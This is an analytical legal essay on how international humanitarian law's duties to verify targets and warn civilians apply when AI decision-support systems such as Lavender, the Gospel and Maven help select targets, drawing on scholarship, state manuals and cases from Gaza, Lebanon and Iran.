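# Who must verify targets and warn civilians when AI helps select military targets

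## What the law requires before an attack and what targeting software does

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a war may fight. It forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to take steps before and during an attack so that civilians do not die through error or carelessness. Lawyers call these steps precautions in attack. One is verification, which means doing everything feasible to check that a target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. Another is effective advance warning, which means notice that can reach the people at risk and gives them a reasonable chance to protect themselves. Armed forces now use software that proposes targets, locates people and estimates how many civilians are near them. Lawyers disagree about how this software affects the two duties and the people who owe them.

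In a hypothetical case, a commander plans to bomb a six-storey apartment block at nine in the evening because intelligence places a senior member of an armed group in a third-floor flat. The commander has to establish whether the man belongs to the group, whether the flat is his and whether he is there that night. Sixty people lived in the block before the war, so the commander also needs to know how many remain, whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would spare them, and whether the deaths still expected would be excessive for the military value of the strike. The commander must also consider whether hitting something else would achieve much the same result, and whether anyone can warn the residents without also warning the man. The force also has to decide who would call off the attack if a drone showed children on the stairs at five to nine.

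### Article 57, step by step

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duties to verify targets and warn civilians. It opens with a duty to take constant care, in military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, thinks this duty must have some content of its own, although many readers treat it as a preamble, because it applies more widely than the paragraph that follows. That paragraph covers "attacks", which are acts of violence against the enemy, whereas constant care covers "military operations", which include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting.

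The commander must next verify the man and the flat. Quéguiner reads this duty as also covering the surroundings, because nobody can judge the harm to neighbours without knowing who they are. He does not read it as requiring the commander to be right. But a commander in doubt must get more information before attacking, and a raid on mere suspicion violates the law.

The choice of means and methods includes the direction and timing of an attack as well as the size of the bomb. In the 1991 Gulf war, coalition pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb falling short or long would land in the river and not on houses. In Iraq in 2003, US forces tried to strike cities at night, when people had left the streets. The same reasoning favors attacking an apartment block during the day, because the residents are at home at night.

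Proportionality then requires the commander to refrain from any attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. After that the article turns to attacks already under way. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop, for good or until someone has checked. Quéguiner gives the example of a convoy that NATO aircraft were bombing in Yugoslavia on 14 April 1999. Planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled all attacks when it reported civilian vehicles among the military ones. (The doubts, he adds, should have come before the first bombs.)

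The warning clause follows, and a last paragraph requires an attacker with a choice between targets of similar military value to choose the one where an attack would endanger civilians least.

| Step | Whom the text names | What qualifies the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care, 57(1) | Nobody | Nothing; it covers all military operations |
| Verification, 57(2)(a)(i) | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | "Everything feasible" |
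| Means and methods, 57(2)(a)(ii) | The same people | "All feasible precautions" |
| Proportionality, 57(2)(a)(iii) | The same people | No mention of feasibility |
| Cancelling or suspending, 57(2)(b) | Nobody | "If it becomes apparent" |
| Warning, 57(2)(c) | Nobody | "Unless circumstances do not permit" |
| Choice between targets, 57(3) | Nobody | Only when a choice is possible |

CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in a legal toolkit from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, notes that the standards vary from one precaution to the next. As a result, a commander who skipped a check can argue that it was not feasible, but that argument is no defence to a disproportionate attack.

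### Who has to act

Much of the later disagreement starts with the middle column of the table. Verification falls on the people who plan or decide on an attack. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise lists verification, choice of means and proportionality as additional obligations of that group, and lists cancelling an attack and warning civilians separately.

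The clause on cancelling an attack does not name who must act, which widens the duty. The people who decide on attacks are often not the people who carry them out, and Quéguiner reads the clause as binding every member of the armed forces who learns something during the operation that the planners did not know. An aircrew that sees a protective emblem on its target must hold off, report it and ask for confirmation. Britain accepts the clause only for those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack".

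The warning clause, by contrast, requires that "effective advance warning shall be given" without saying who must give it. Older texts did say. The Brussels Declaration of 1874 put the duty on the officer in command of the attacking force, who alone answered for a failure. The 1977 wording still binds the state or armed group as a whole, but it doesn't settle who inside the force must give the warning. The planners are the natural candidates because they know the time and place of the strike, but a force could give the job to a separate office and still comply with the text. That office would then depend on information from the planners or their software about who was in the building.

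Rank does not settle who must verify targets. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it accepted the second paragraph of Article 57 only for commanders at battalion or group level and above, because it thought the paragraph put too heavy a load on junior officers. It withdrew that reservation on 17 June 2005, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2005). No declaration still in force appears to limit verification to certain ranks. If anything, the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand declarations suggest that the duty is not limited by rank, since they refer to "military commanders and others responsible for planning, deciding upon, or executing attacks".

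In a roundtable talk from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021), the speaker also rejects limiting the duty by rank and ties it to authority and practical capability. That reading matters for reviewers, who accept or reject a targeting system's proposals. A lieutenant who reviews targets may not plan attacks or command anyone, but if the lieutenant's approval in practice decides that the block goes on the strike list, it is hard to see why the duty would not apply.

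### What "feasible" means

Negotiators argued at length about the word "feasible". When Britain signed the Protocol, it declared that the word meant what was practicable in all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Under that last phrase, a force could drop any precaution that hindered its operations. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it changed the declaration to refer to "humanitarian and military considerations" together. Verdragenbank's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, shows that Canada and Spain use nearly the same words.

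Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats a precaution as feasible if the civilian harm it would prevent outweighs its military burden, which includes delay, staff time, danger to the attacker's own troops and real targets that escape. Another hour of drone surveillance over the apartment block might be a negligible burden on a quiet day but a heavy one if the force has only one drone for the whole front. The declarations require only what is practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A state could accept that without agreeing that every precaution depends on whether the harm prevented outweighs the burden.

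What the law requires of a force depends partly on its equipment. Quéguiner finds that a force must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available, though it has no duty to own advanced reconnaissance equipment. A force with cameras over a city all day therefore has fewer excuses than one without. When a target appears suddenly, he accepts a faster analysis against criteria the force has already set, provided that the procedure still leaves room for real precautions. Britain, Australia and New Zealand have declared that commanders decide on the information available to them at the time. Canada adds that nobody may judge them on facts that came to light later.

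### The United States and Israel

Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 does not bind them as a treaty. They are still bound by customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law. The ICRC matches the parts of Article 57 to Rules 15 to 21 of its study of customary law. There is little dispute that the duty to verify targets is customary. Wolf considers it likely to be custom both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups, and Quéguiner argues that the 1977 text merely wrote down existing law.

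The wording of the duty is less settled. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, both governments accept a duty to take feasible precautions, but their definitions do not say "all feasible precautions" or include constant care. Both also treat the duty as part of the proportionality analysis. The ICRC considers the missing elements to be customary law that binds both states anyway.

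These differences probably matter little for the commander's check on the flat, because every version requires feasible verification. They matter more before an attack is planned, because a state that does not accept constant care can more easily argue that it owes civilians no precautions until someone starts to plan a particular attack. Treating precautions as part of proportionality is also a problem, because under the treaty the commander must verify that the man is a fighter even if he lives alone and no bystander is at risk.

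### From a war aim to a strike

Military manuals divide targeting into stages. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses the stages in several manuals into four. First, commanders set the goals. Second, staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Third, forces find the target and strike it. Fourth, someone assesses the effect. In practice the stages overlap and repeat. US doctrine also divides the strike itself into six steps, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", which mean detecting something, establishing where it is, following it, choosing how to attack it, attacking it and looking at the result.

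Targeting software separates identifying someone as a fighter from locating him, which older procedures rarely needed to do. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform does both at a glance. When a computer picks a name out of records, Wolf observes, someone still has to find the man later and confirm that the person at the address is the person on the list. A mistake at either step can kill a civilian.

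A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks, locates or assesses targets while a person formally decides on the attack. Its output can be a list of buildings or other objects, on which the apartment block might appear as a suspected command post, or a score for a person. Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza, is said to have rated most residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Locating tools supply a place and a time. Another reported Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a listed man reached his home. Wolf relies on press accounts for both systems and stresses that their accuracy is in dispute. Locating tools had a weakness before AI. US forces in Iraq in 2003 used satellite-phone intercepts to locate enemy leaders, but Quéguiner remarks that tracing a phone does not necessarily lead to its owner.

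The remaining output is a presence estimate, a calculated number of civilians at or near the target. Just Security describes the method that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. A system compares phone activity in a district with its prewar level to infer what share of the residents has left, and intelligence officers then assume that every building has emptied at the same rate. If half the district's residents have left, an apartment block that housed sixty people is assumed to hold thirty, without anyone checking. That figure goes into the proportionality judgement and also affects the decision whether to warn civilians, because the treaty requires warning only of attacks "which may affect the civilian population". An estimate of zero can lead planners to decide that no warning is required before anyone has considered how to reach the residents.

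### Support for a decision, or a decision

Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may strike it at once, whereas a person has to act on a decision-support system's error before it causes harm. Autonomous weapons also operate only at the strike stage, while decision-support systems can influence the choice of targets long before. The use of AI does not separate the two categories, since some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons.

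The boundary can become unclear in use. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that these systems are harmless aids. On their reading of the reported Israeli practice, software is now used to identify, select and nominate targets, which can displace human judgement in decisions with legal weight. Human review becomes a formality if the reviewer approves everything, and part of their concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence.

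The harm such a reviewer does depends on how often the software is wrong, which can be measured in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of civilians or civilian objects that a system wrongly marks as targets. The false discovery rate is the share of a system's proposed targets that are civilian. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for both, but they can differ widely. Suppose a system screens 100,000 civilians and wrongly marks 1,000 of them, a false positive rate of 1 percent. If it also correctly marks 1,000 fighters, half of its proposed targets are civilians, a false discovery rate of 50 percent.

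## When civilians must be warned, and what makes a warning effective

The first modern rule on warning civilians dates from the American Civil War. Under Article 19 of the Lieber Code, which the US War Department issued to its armies in 1863, a commander had to tell the enemy "whenever admissible" before bombarding a place, so that noncombatants could leave. A commander who needed surprise could keep quiet. Practice was looser. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman (2011), in *Warning Civilians Prior to Attack under International Law*, recount that General Sherman's army attacked Atlanta without notice in August 1864, while people were still fleeing the city, and that Sherman afterwards denied having owed anyone a warning. (Both authors are Israeli military lawyers, and much of their article defends Israeli practice.)

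The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 made the rule treaty law. Before a bombardment, the officer in command had to do everything in his power to warn the authorities of the place, except in an assault, which lawyers understood as a surprise attack. The rule suited siege artillery, because a town could not move its forts and the gunners lost little by giving warning. Bomber crews, however, relied on surprise, and the 1923 draft rules on air warfare left warnings out. In the Second World War, air forces mostly bombed enemy territory without warning, though the United States gave the Skoda arms works in Czechoslovakia ninety minutes' notice. By 1971, when the ICRC was preparing a report for a conference of government experts, most of the experts thought the rule "had fallen into disuse".

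Six years later, states nevertheless wrote the duty to warn into Article 57, by ninety votes to none with four abstentions. The clause requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances rule it out. This exception is wider than the earlier one, which covered only assaults, although some delegations had wanted no exception. The clause also no longer names the authorities as the people to warn, and armed forces now usually warn civilians directly.

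The United States and Israel accept this duty more readily than the duty of constant care, and the arguments are about what it requires. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, points out in the Lieber Institute's *The IDF, Hamas, and the Duty to Warn* (2023) that the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual repeats the clause almost word for word, and that Israel does not dispute that it is customary law.

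### Attacks that "may affect" civilians

Most military lawyers read the duty to warn of attacks that "may affect the civilian population" narrowly, though the wording could cover even a broken shopfront or a power cut. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, written by a group of experts under a Harvard programme, limits the duty to attacks that may kill or injure civilians. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman think this matches what states do, since they found no example of a force warning people about damage to empty buildings. Schmitt agrees and adds that the duty applies only if civilians could avoid or reduce the harm by heeding the warning.

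The word "may" is harder to interpret. It makes the treaty duty to warn depend on the possibility that an attack will affect civilians. Under the British manual of 2004, the question of a warning does not arise where there is no civilian population or where the attack will not affect civilians at all. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* of 2010 applies the rule only "if civilians are present", which, read literally, makes the duty depend on a fact the attacker often does not know. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman judge the commander by the information available at the time, but they also hold that a commander in reasonable doubt should warn, unless circumstances do not permit. Schmitt calls that wise advice. Applied to the apartment block with sixty pre-war residents, it means a commander who cannot tell whether the last family has left should treat the strike as one that may affect civilians.

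The people to warn are those whom the attack is likely to kill or injure, so who they are depends on the weapon. The Harvard manual's experts could not agree on whether the duty covers only people close to the target. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman think that limit is too restrictive. They argue that a force using a small, accurate munition need not warn people in the next street, but that before heavy bombing it must warn everyone in the area where people might die.

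### "Effective" and "advance"

A warning can be legally effective even if it saves no one. Schmitt writes that it must reach the civilians at risk and be reasonably expected to reduce the danger to them. The British manual requires a warning to be timely, and specific and comprehensive enough for people to take shelter or leave. According to the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem (2015), a UN commission on the 2014 Gaza war said that residents must understand the warning and be able to act on it. A human rights statement published by Common Dreams (2009) also treats the length of notice and the ability to flee as factors.

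These tests are worded similarly but differ on whose view of the situation counts. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the United Nations Fact Finding Mission on the Gaza Conflict* (2009), known as the Goldstone Report, says that effectiveness depends partly on how civilians would see their circumstances when deciding what to do. The Israeli lawyers Sharvit Baruch and Neuman object that this neglects the attacker's constraints, and they assess a warning on the information the commander had when issuing it. Suppose a family ignores a call to leave because it has heard shelling on the only road out. The family's fear bears directly on whether the warning was effective under the UN mission's approach, but under the lawyers' approach it matters only to the extent that the commander's information showed the danger on the road.

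A warning can come too early as well as too late. NATO bombed the state television and radio building in Belgrade on 23 April 1999, apparently eleven days after the Yugoslav authorities had received a warning. Staff had left the building at first but had returned by the time of the attack, believing the threat had passed. A report to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal still suggested the notice might have been sufficient. That seems generous to NATO, since people who have good reason to think a warning has expired have little chance to protect themselves.

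The amount of warning civilians need depends on how many people have to move and how far, so a village needs more time than a building, and a region needs more still. The commander may also consider how the enemy would use the time, such as by carrying weapons out of the building or hiding among the people leaving. If civilians cannot get away safely before the strike, Sharvit Baruch and Neuman suggest telling them to stay indoors and take cover.

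### How specific a warning must be

US manuals require little detail in warnings. Under the Army handbook, a warning need not give the time or place of the attack and can go out by broadcast or leaflet. The US naval handbook of 2007 favors general warnings where specific ones would endanger the force or its mission. Vague notice a day ahead may also help civilians more than an exact address two minutes before the bomb. But a general warning often assumes knowledge that civilians do not have. When a leaflet tells people to stay away from places where fighters operate, a family living above a fighter can comply only if it knows he is one.

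Quéguiner accepts general warnings but thinks a commander must add more precise ones whenever possible or necessary. He gives the example of essential infrastructure where civilian staff are present almost all the time. They cannot abandon a public service merely because the enemy has declared it a target, so they need to know when the attack is coming. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman reject his broader suggestion that an attacker must ensure the immunity of civilians, which they think the law does not require and is usually impossible. But they accept that a specific warning may be due when people would otherwise not know how to protect themselves. In 2008 Georgia announced a three-hour ceasefire so that civilians could leave Tskhinvali, then attacked the town that night without a further general warning. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman concede that Georgia might have owed the people left behind another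 warning, if circumstances permitted, so that they could take shelter.

They do not accept the UN mission's view that a warning should, as far as possible, tell civilians where to find safety. Article 58 of the Protocol makes the defending side responsible for protecting its own population from the effects of attacks, and the attacker may know little about local shelters and roads. Schmitt also finds no duty to designate safe areas, use every available method or repeat a warning that people ignored.

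Israel has often done more than this minimum. According to an official Israeli account, it made about 165,000 phone calls and dropped some 2.5 million leaflets during its 2008–9 operation in Gaza. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman attribute such efforts partly to policy and morality, and to unusually good intelligence on Gaza, and conclude that they cannot set a legal standard for anyone. Their argument is sound as a matter of customary law, because one state's practice does not make a general rule. It is less convincing on what circumstances permit, because an army that has a phone number for every flat in a block can hardly claim that it could only drop leaflets. They could answer that the army owes nothing further once the leaflets have given an effective warning, but that depends on whether a leaflet for a whole district gives the residents of one building enough information.

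### When an attacker may stay silent

Sharvit Baruch and Neuman sort the exceptions to the duty to warn into four groups. A warning may defeat the mission, endanger the attacking force or take too long, as when a rocket is about to launch. There may also be no means of reaching the civilians.

States use different terms for how important surprise must be before an attacker may omit a warning. The British manual requires surprise to be "crucial" to success, while the US Army handbook requires only that it be "a key element". A US legal adviser suggested in 1995 that an attacker could omit a warning if surprise would increase the chance of success. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman consider that too broad, since almost any attack is more likely to succeed unannounced. They would allow the omission only if a warning would seriously compromise the mission. They would accept a lower threshold for danger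 to the attacker's own forces, because the British manual requires only that a warning would compromise their safety.

Van den Boogaard (2017), in *Knock on the Roof*, quotes the scholar Janina Dill, who reads the clause more strictly as "warn unless impossible" and holds that an attacker who gives no warning must explain why. Amnesty International (2026) reports strikes in Lebanon in autumn 2024 that came without warning and killed 49 civilians. On Dill's reading, Israel would have to explain what prevented a warning before each strike. "Impossible" is stricter than the treaty's wording, which also allows military reasons for not warning. Still, her view that attackers must warn by default seems sound, and Schmitt also speaks of a presumption that they must.

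Whether an attacker can warn civilians depends largely on whether the target is a building or a person inside it. Schmitt observes that if an armed group uses the apartment block as a headquarters, the attacker may be able to tell the residents to leave and still destroy the building. If the target is a man on the third floor, a warning may let him leave with his neighbours, and surprise may be essential. The same sixty people may therefore get a warning by phone only in the first case, although they face the same danger in both.

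Many targets fall between the two because their value lies in something people can carry away. On 12 July 2006 Israel opened its war in Lebanon by bombing long-range rockets, most of them stored in residential buildings. It gave no warning, because Hezbollah could have moved the rockets to places Israel did not know about. An attacker who cannot name the building may still be able to give a general warning to keep away from weapons stores.

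Withholding a warning also affects proportionality, because the attacker must count the civilians who might have left if warned. The Israeli lawyers Sharvit Baruch and Neuman imagine a large arms depot under a residential building. If a surprise attack would kill too many people for the value of the depot, the commander may have to warn them after all and accept that the enemy will save some of the weapons. The UN mission on Gaza proposed a further test, which would weigh the extra civilian harm from not warning against the advantage of surprise. Schmitt, Sharvit Baruch and Neuman reject it as a second proportionality test that the law does not contain. But Schmitt also endorses an expert group's view that deciding whether to warn is "a balancing exercise", so he and the mission may disagree less than his objection suggests.

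He thinks the need for speed can limit warnings in more situations than incoming fire and fleeting targets. Writing shortly before Israel's ground assault on Gaza in 2023, he argued that an army preparing such an assault needs to hit as many targets as possible quickly, and that this affects whether it can warn. That urgency comes largely from the attacker's own plan. He also considers a warning not feasible when it is likely to bring human shields to the target, while Sharvit Baruch and Neuman leave that question open.

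### The dispute over roof knocking

Roof knocking means firing a small munition at a roof to make the occupants leave before the main strike. Israel used it in Gaza in 2008–9, after some residents had ignored phone warnings and others had gathered at the targets to shield them. The UN Human Rights Council's 2009 mission rejected the method because civilians under bombardment could not be expected to tell a warning explosion from any other, and because firing at an occupied house was itself a form of attack on the people inside.

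The UN commission on the 2014 war also objected that the main strike usually followed within three to five minutes, which is little time for a household with small children or a disabled grandparent. It added that residents of the lower floors might think the knock was meant for the building next door. Amnesty International's Philip Luther argued that a missile fired at a civilian home can never be an effective warning. The World (2016) reported that Amnesty had documented civilians killed or injured by such missiles.

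Schmitt answers that Israel uses roof knocking only on military objectives, and only when people have ignored other warnings or when other warnings are impracticable. He argues that the method is meant to save civilians, so interpreting the law to forbid it would defeat the law's own aim. Avner Shemla Kadosh gives a longer defence in *The Practice of "Roof Knocking" from the Perspective of International Law*, published in 2021 by the Israeli research institute INSS. He describes the knock as the last in a series of warnings, with operators watching the building on live video to see whether people come out. He considers a few minutes between the knock and the strike a reasonable compromise, because a longer interval would let fighters remove their weapons and might persuade residents that the danger was over. He acknowledges that a knock apparently killed two youths on a roof in 2018, but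 treats this as a rare case.

He argues that the knock is not an attack directed at civilians, because the Protocol defines attacks as violence "against the adversary" and the munition hits a military objective in order to get civilians out of it. That is persuasive for the target building. It is harder to accept for a neighbouring building, which the force may want to empty because the main strike will damage it. Shemla Kadosh suggests that the knock might be permitted there too if it is called a precaution in the choice of means rather than a warning, though he leaves the point open. Van den Boogaard cites an Israeli military report on a case in Gaza in which the army fired warning munitions at the roofs of both a building with a weapons cache and the building beside it.

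The argument that the knock is an effective warning holds only where earlier warnings reached people. A resident who has just had a call naming the building will probably understand the knock, but one who has had no call hears only an explosion during an air raid. Shemla Kadosh concedes that the knock has sometimes come first. He blames Hamas for obstructing the ordinary warnings, but that doesn't help the resident understand the knock. The Dutch government took a middle position in 2016, saying that the method can be lawful if it meets the requirements for precautions and poses no danger to civilians, which has to be judged case by case.

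### People who stay behind

Civilians who stay after a warning remain civilians. They may stay because they are ill, because they fear the journey or the armed group, or because they support the group. Schmitt regards the motive as irrelevant, and Sharvit Baruch and Neuman call the point incontrovertible. The attacker must still count these people in the proportionality judgement and take feasible precautions to spare them. Amnesty alleged in 2023 that Israeli leaflets had threatened to treat people who stayed in northern Gaza as accomplices of a terrorist organisation. Schmitt replied that this did not match the leaflets the army had published, but agreed that any such threat would be unlawful.

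Sharvit Baruch and Neuman also observe that after a successful evacuation, most of the people left in an area are fighters. Even where that is true, a commander cannot be certain from it that a particular person is a fighter or that a particular house has no civilians inside. In its account of the 2008–9 operation, Israel maintained that its forces did not presume civilians had left solely because leaflets had been dropped.

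### When the attacker believes a building is empty

Schmitt describes an attacker who gives no warning because they believe a building is empty, but civilians turn out to be inside. On his account, the attacker has not breached the duty to warn, provided the belief was reasonable, because the rule against hindsight also applies to warnings.

An attacker can have good reason to believe that civilians have heeded a warning and still be wrong. On 1 January 2009 Israel bombed a Hamas compound in the Jabaliya refugee camp that included the house of Nazar Ri'an, a senior Hamas figure. The Israeli government said the target was the weapons stored there, not Ri'an. The army dropped leaflets, telephoned the residents and fired warning munitions thirteen and nine minutes before the strike. Its surveillance showed a group leaving, and it concluded that the buildings were empty. But Ri'an and his family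 had stayed, and they died in the strike.

That belief came from calls to the residents and from watching the doors. A presence estimate for a whole district gives much weaker support for such a belief about any one building. Suppose software estimates that only one resident in two hundred remains in a district. For a block of sixty people, the expected number is 0.3, which a screen may round to zero. If people left independently of one another, the chance that at least one is still in the block is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26 percent. If they left as twelve families of five, it is 1 − 0.995^12, or about 6 percent. The screen would show the same zero in both cases, although some commanders might consider 6 percent too small to count as reasonable doubt and few could say that of 26 percent.

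### From a software output to a warning, or none

Before deciding whether to warn the residents of the block, the force has to answer several questions, and the answer to one often determines whether it asks the next. Software can provide part of each answer.

| Question | What software may supply | How a mistake can prevent a warning |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | A building on a list, or a name with a score | A civilian marked as a fighter becomes someone to take by surprise |
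| Are civilians there? | A presence estimate | With an estimate of zero, there seems to be nobody to warn |
| Is surprise needed? | Tracking data on whether the target moves | An exaggerated risk of escape becomes a reason for silence |
| How much time is left? | An alert that a person has arrived, or a forecast of when he will leave | A window that looks too short rules out phone calls |

The 2023 update of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual requires US forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Outdated information can overcome that presumption. In the first hours of the 2026 war on Iran, a US missile hit a school in Minab that had once been a military building. According to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, defence officials said that the government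 had intelligence on the building's conversion but that it never reached the planners.

Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that US service members use two AI systems, Maven and AskSage, to assess the civilian environment around targets. It draws on *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Over the same period, the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from forty staff to nine. Truthout also mentions reports that AI helped select the Minab school as a target.

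Suppose software wrongly identifies a schoolteacher on the third floor as the senior fighter. Without that mistake, there would be no attack. Once the force accepts the identification, surprise seems essential because the target might escape, so the force doesn't warn the residents. The staff who considered surprise and timing may have reasoned well from the information they had. They may have counted all sixty residents correctly and still found a lawful reason not to warn them.

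Now suppose the target is real and the teacher has nothing to do with it. An armed group keeps heavy rocket-making machinery in the basement, and nobody could move it in an hour. A warning disadvantages the attacker least with this kind of target. But the presence estimate for the block is zero, so the planners see no civilians whom the attack may affect. They therefore never consider whether surprise is necessary or how much time there is, and a family that would have left after one phone call stays at home.

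If an estimate of zero civilians leads a force to skip the warning call, the force also loses a chance to discover its mistake. Schmitt notes that Israeli warning teams phone residents partly to learn how many people are in a building. If someone answers in a block that is supposed to be empty, the force knows its estimate is wrong. Without the call, the same zero goes into the proportionality judgement as the number of civilians the force expects to kill. An unnecessary call to an empty building with machinery in the basement would have put the attacker at very little disadvantage. On Schmitt's reading, if the commander's reliance on the estimate was reasonable, the attacker never owed the family in the block a warning, so the family has no claim under the warning clause.

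## First view: the commander verifies and warns, and software changes nothing in law

The most traditional view is that the commander must verify targets and warn civilians, whatever equipment the staff used. On this view, a program that proposes targets is a source of information, like an aerial photograph or an informer, and the person who decides on the attack owes civilians the same two duties as before. The Israeli military takes this position, US officials speak in similar terms, and several scholars of the law of war defend it.

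### The Israeli and US positions

The Israel Defense Forces set out their position most fully in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026), which responds to press reports about Lavender and Habsora, also known as the Gospel. It describes Habsora as a system that combines data from many sources and suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to examine, and Lavender as a database that links existing information about suspected members of armed groups. Analysts may not use either tool's output as the sole basis for a target, however accurate the tool is. A trained analyst must examine the material independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Other officers then plan the strike, and an operational commander decides whether to carry it out. In a separate reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied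 using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one.

US officials talk mostly about the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the 2026 war on Iran, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon official told CNN, more precisely, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, 2026). That covers more people than the commander. A reviewer who accepts a proposed target would presumably count as an operator.

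Hegseth's assurance would be true even if a commander approved a list of targets without reading it. It identifies who decided, but the duty to verify concerns what that person did beforehand. The IDF's account is more useful here because it describes the checks that analysts and officers must make before the commander decides.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new text. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use, and it cautions against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. But it describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The traditional view would be hard to extend to such systems, because it assumes that a person decides on each attack.

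### The argument for the view

This view rests on the premise that the law addresses people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), the Israeli researchers Mimran and Dahan point out that IHL measures conduct against a reasonable military commander, a human standard that makes no sense for a computer. They conclude that the law does not allow a system to target people with no human involvement. With Magda Pacholska and Lena Trabucco, they had argued in *Beyond the Headlines* (Articles of War, 2024) that the Gospel is neither a weapon nor a decision-maker, since commanders may disregard its recommendations. The duty to verify therefore binds the commander rather than the program, and using a program is not enough to fulfil it.

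On this view, the program's output is intelligence, one more imperfect source for the staff to weigh. Commanders rarely see a target themselves, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I accepts that they will rely on what others tell them (Voss, 2025, *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*). The US Law of War Manual also lets them rely on information from "other persons or means". Each kind of intelligence has familiar weaknesses. For example, a photograph shows one moment and cannot show the inside of a building, and an intercepted call reveals only what the speaker believes.

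Schmitt makes the fullest case for this step in Articles of War's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He describes an analyst who has an intercepted call about a coming rocket attack, made from a suspect's mobile phone. The analyst queries Lavender and gets every data point collected on that suspect. A person could do the same search by hand, but more slowly and with more chance of missing something. Schmitt expects such tools to reduce errors by finding overlooked reports, updating old data and giving analysts more time to think. He considers it arguable that, in some circumstances, a force that failed to use them would breach its duty to take feasible precautions. If he is right, software changes what a commander must do to satisfy that duty, even though the wording of the duty stays the same.

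The commander's conclusion must also be reasonable. Schmitt's test is whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that the person or object was a lawful target. The US manual sets no fixed standard of proof and allows an attack despite some doubt, provided that commanders decide in good faith on the information available and take feasible precautions to verify the target. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), William Boothby takes good faith to mean an honest and genuine belief, and agrees with the manual that speculation is not enough. Honesty alone would be a weak test, since a careless commander can be sincere. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of the strike on the Minab school would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

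Defenders of this view also point to the reviews that follow a software suggestion. Press reports alleged that reviewers spent about twenty seconds on some of Lavender's proposals. Mimran and Dahan call that alarming if accurate, but reply that the reports describe only a preliminary step. The proposal then goes to a "target room", where lawyers, engineers, operational advisers and more senior intelligence officers can reject it. Schmitt agrees that nobody can judge one step without knowing the rest. He adds that staff can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but verifying a suspected fighter who is not in combat takes far more work.

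This emphasis on human control can also count against the attacker, because if people make every decision, they cannot blame the software for the results. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Noah Sylvia writes that Israeli military lawyers must sign off every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. He concludes that human operators knew of and consented to every strike, and that most of the civilian harm from air strikes was intentional and accounted for.

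### What follows for warnings

The commander also decides whether to warn, even if another office makes the phone calls. For the apartment block, the software's estimate of zero residents has the same status as a scout's report that the building is empty. Commanders may lawfully rely on either if they do so honestly and reasonably.

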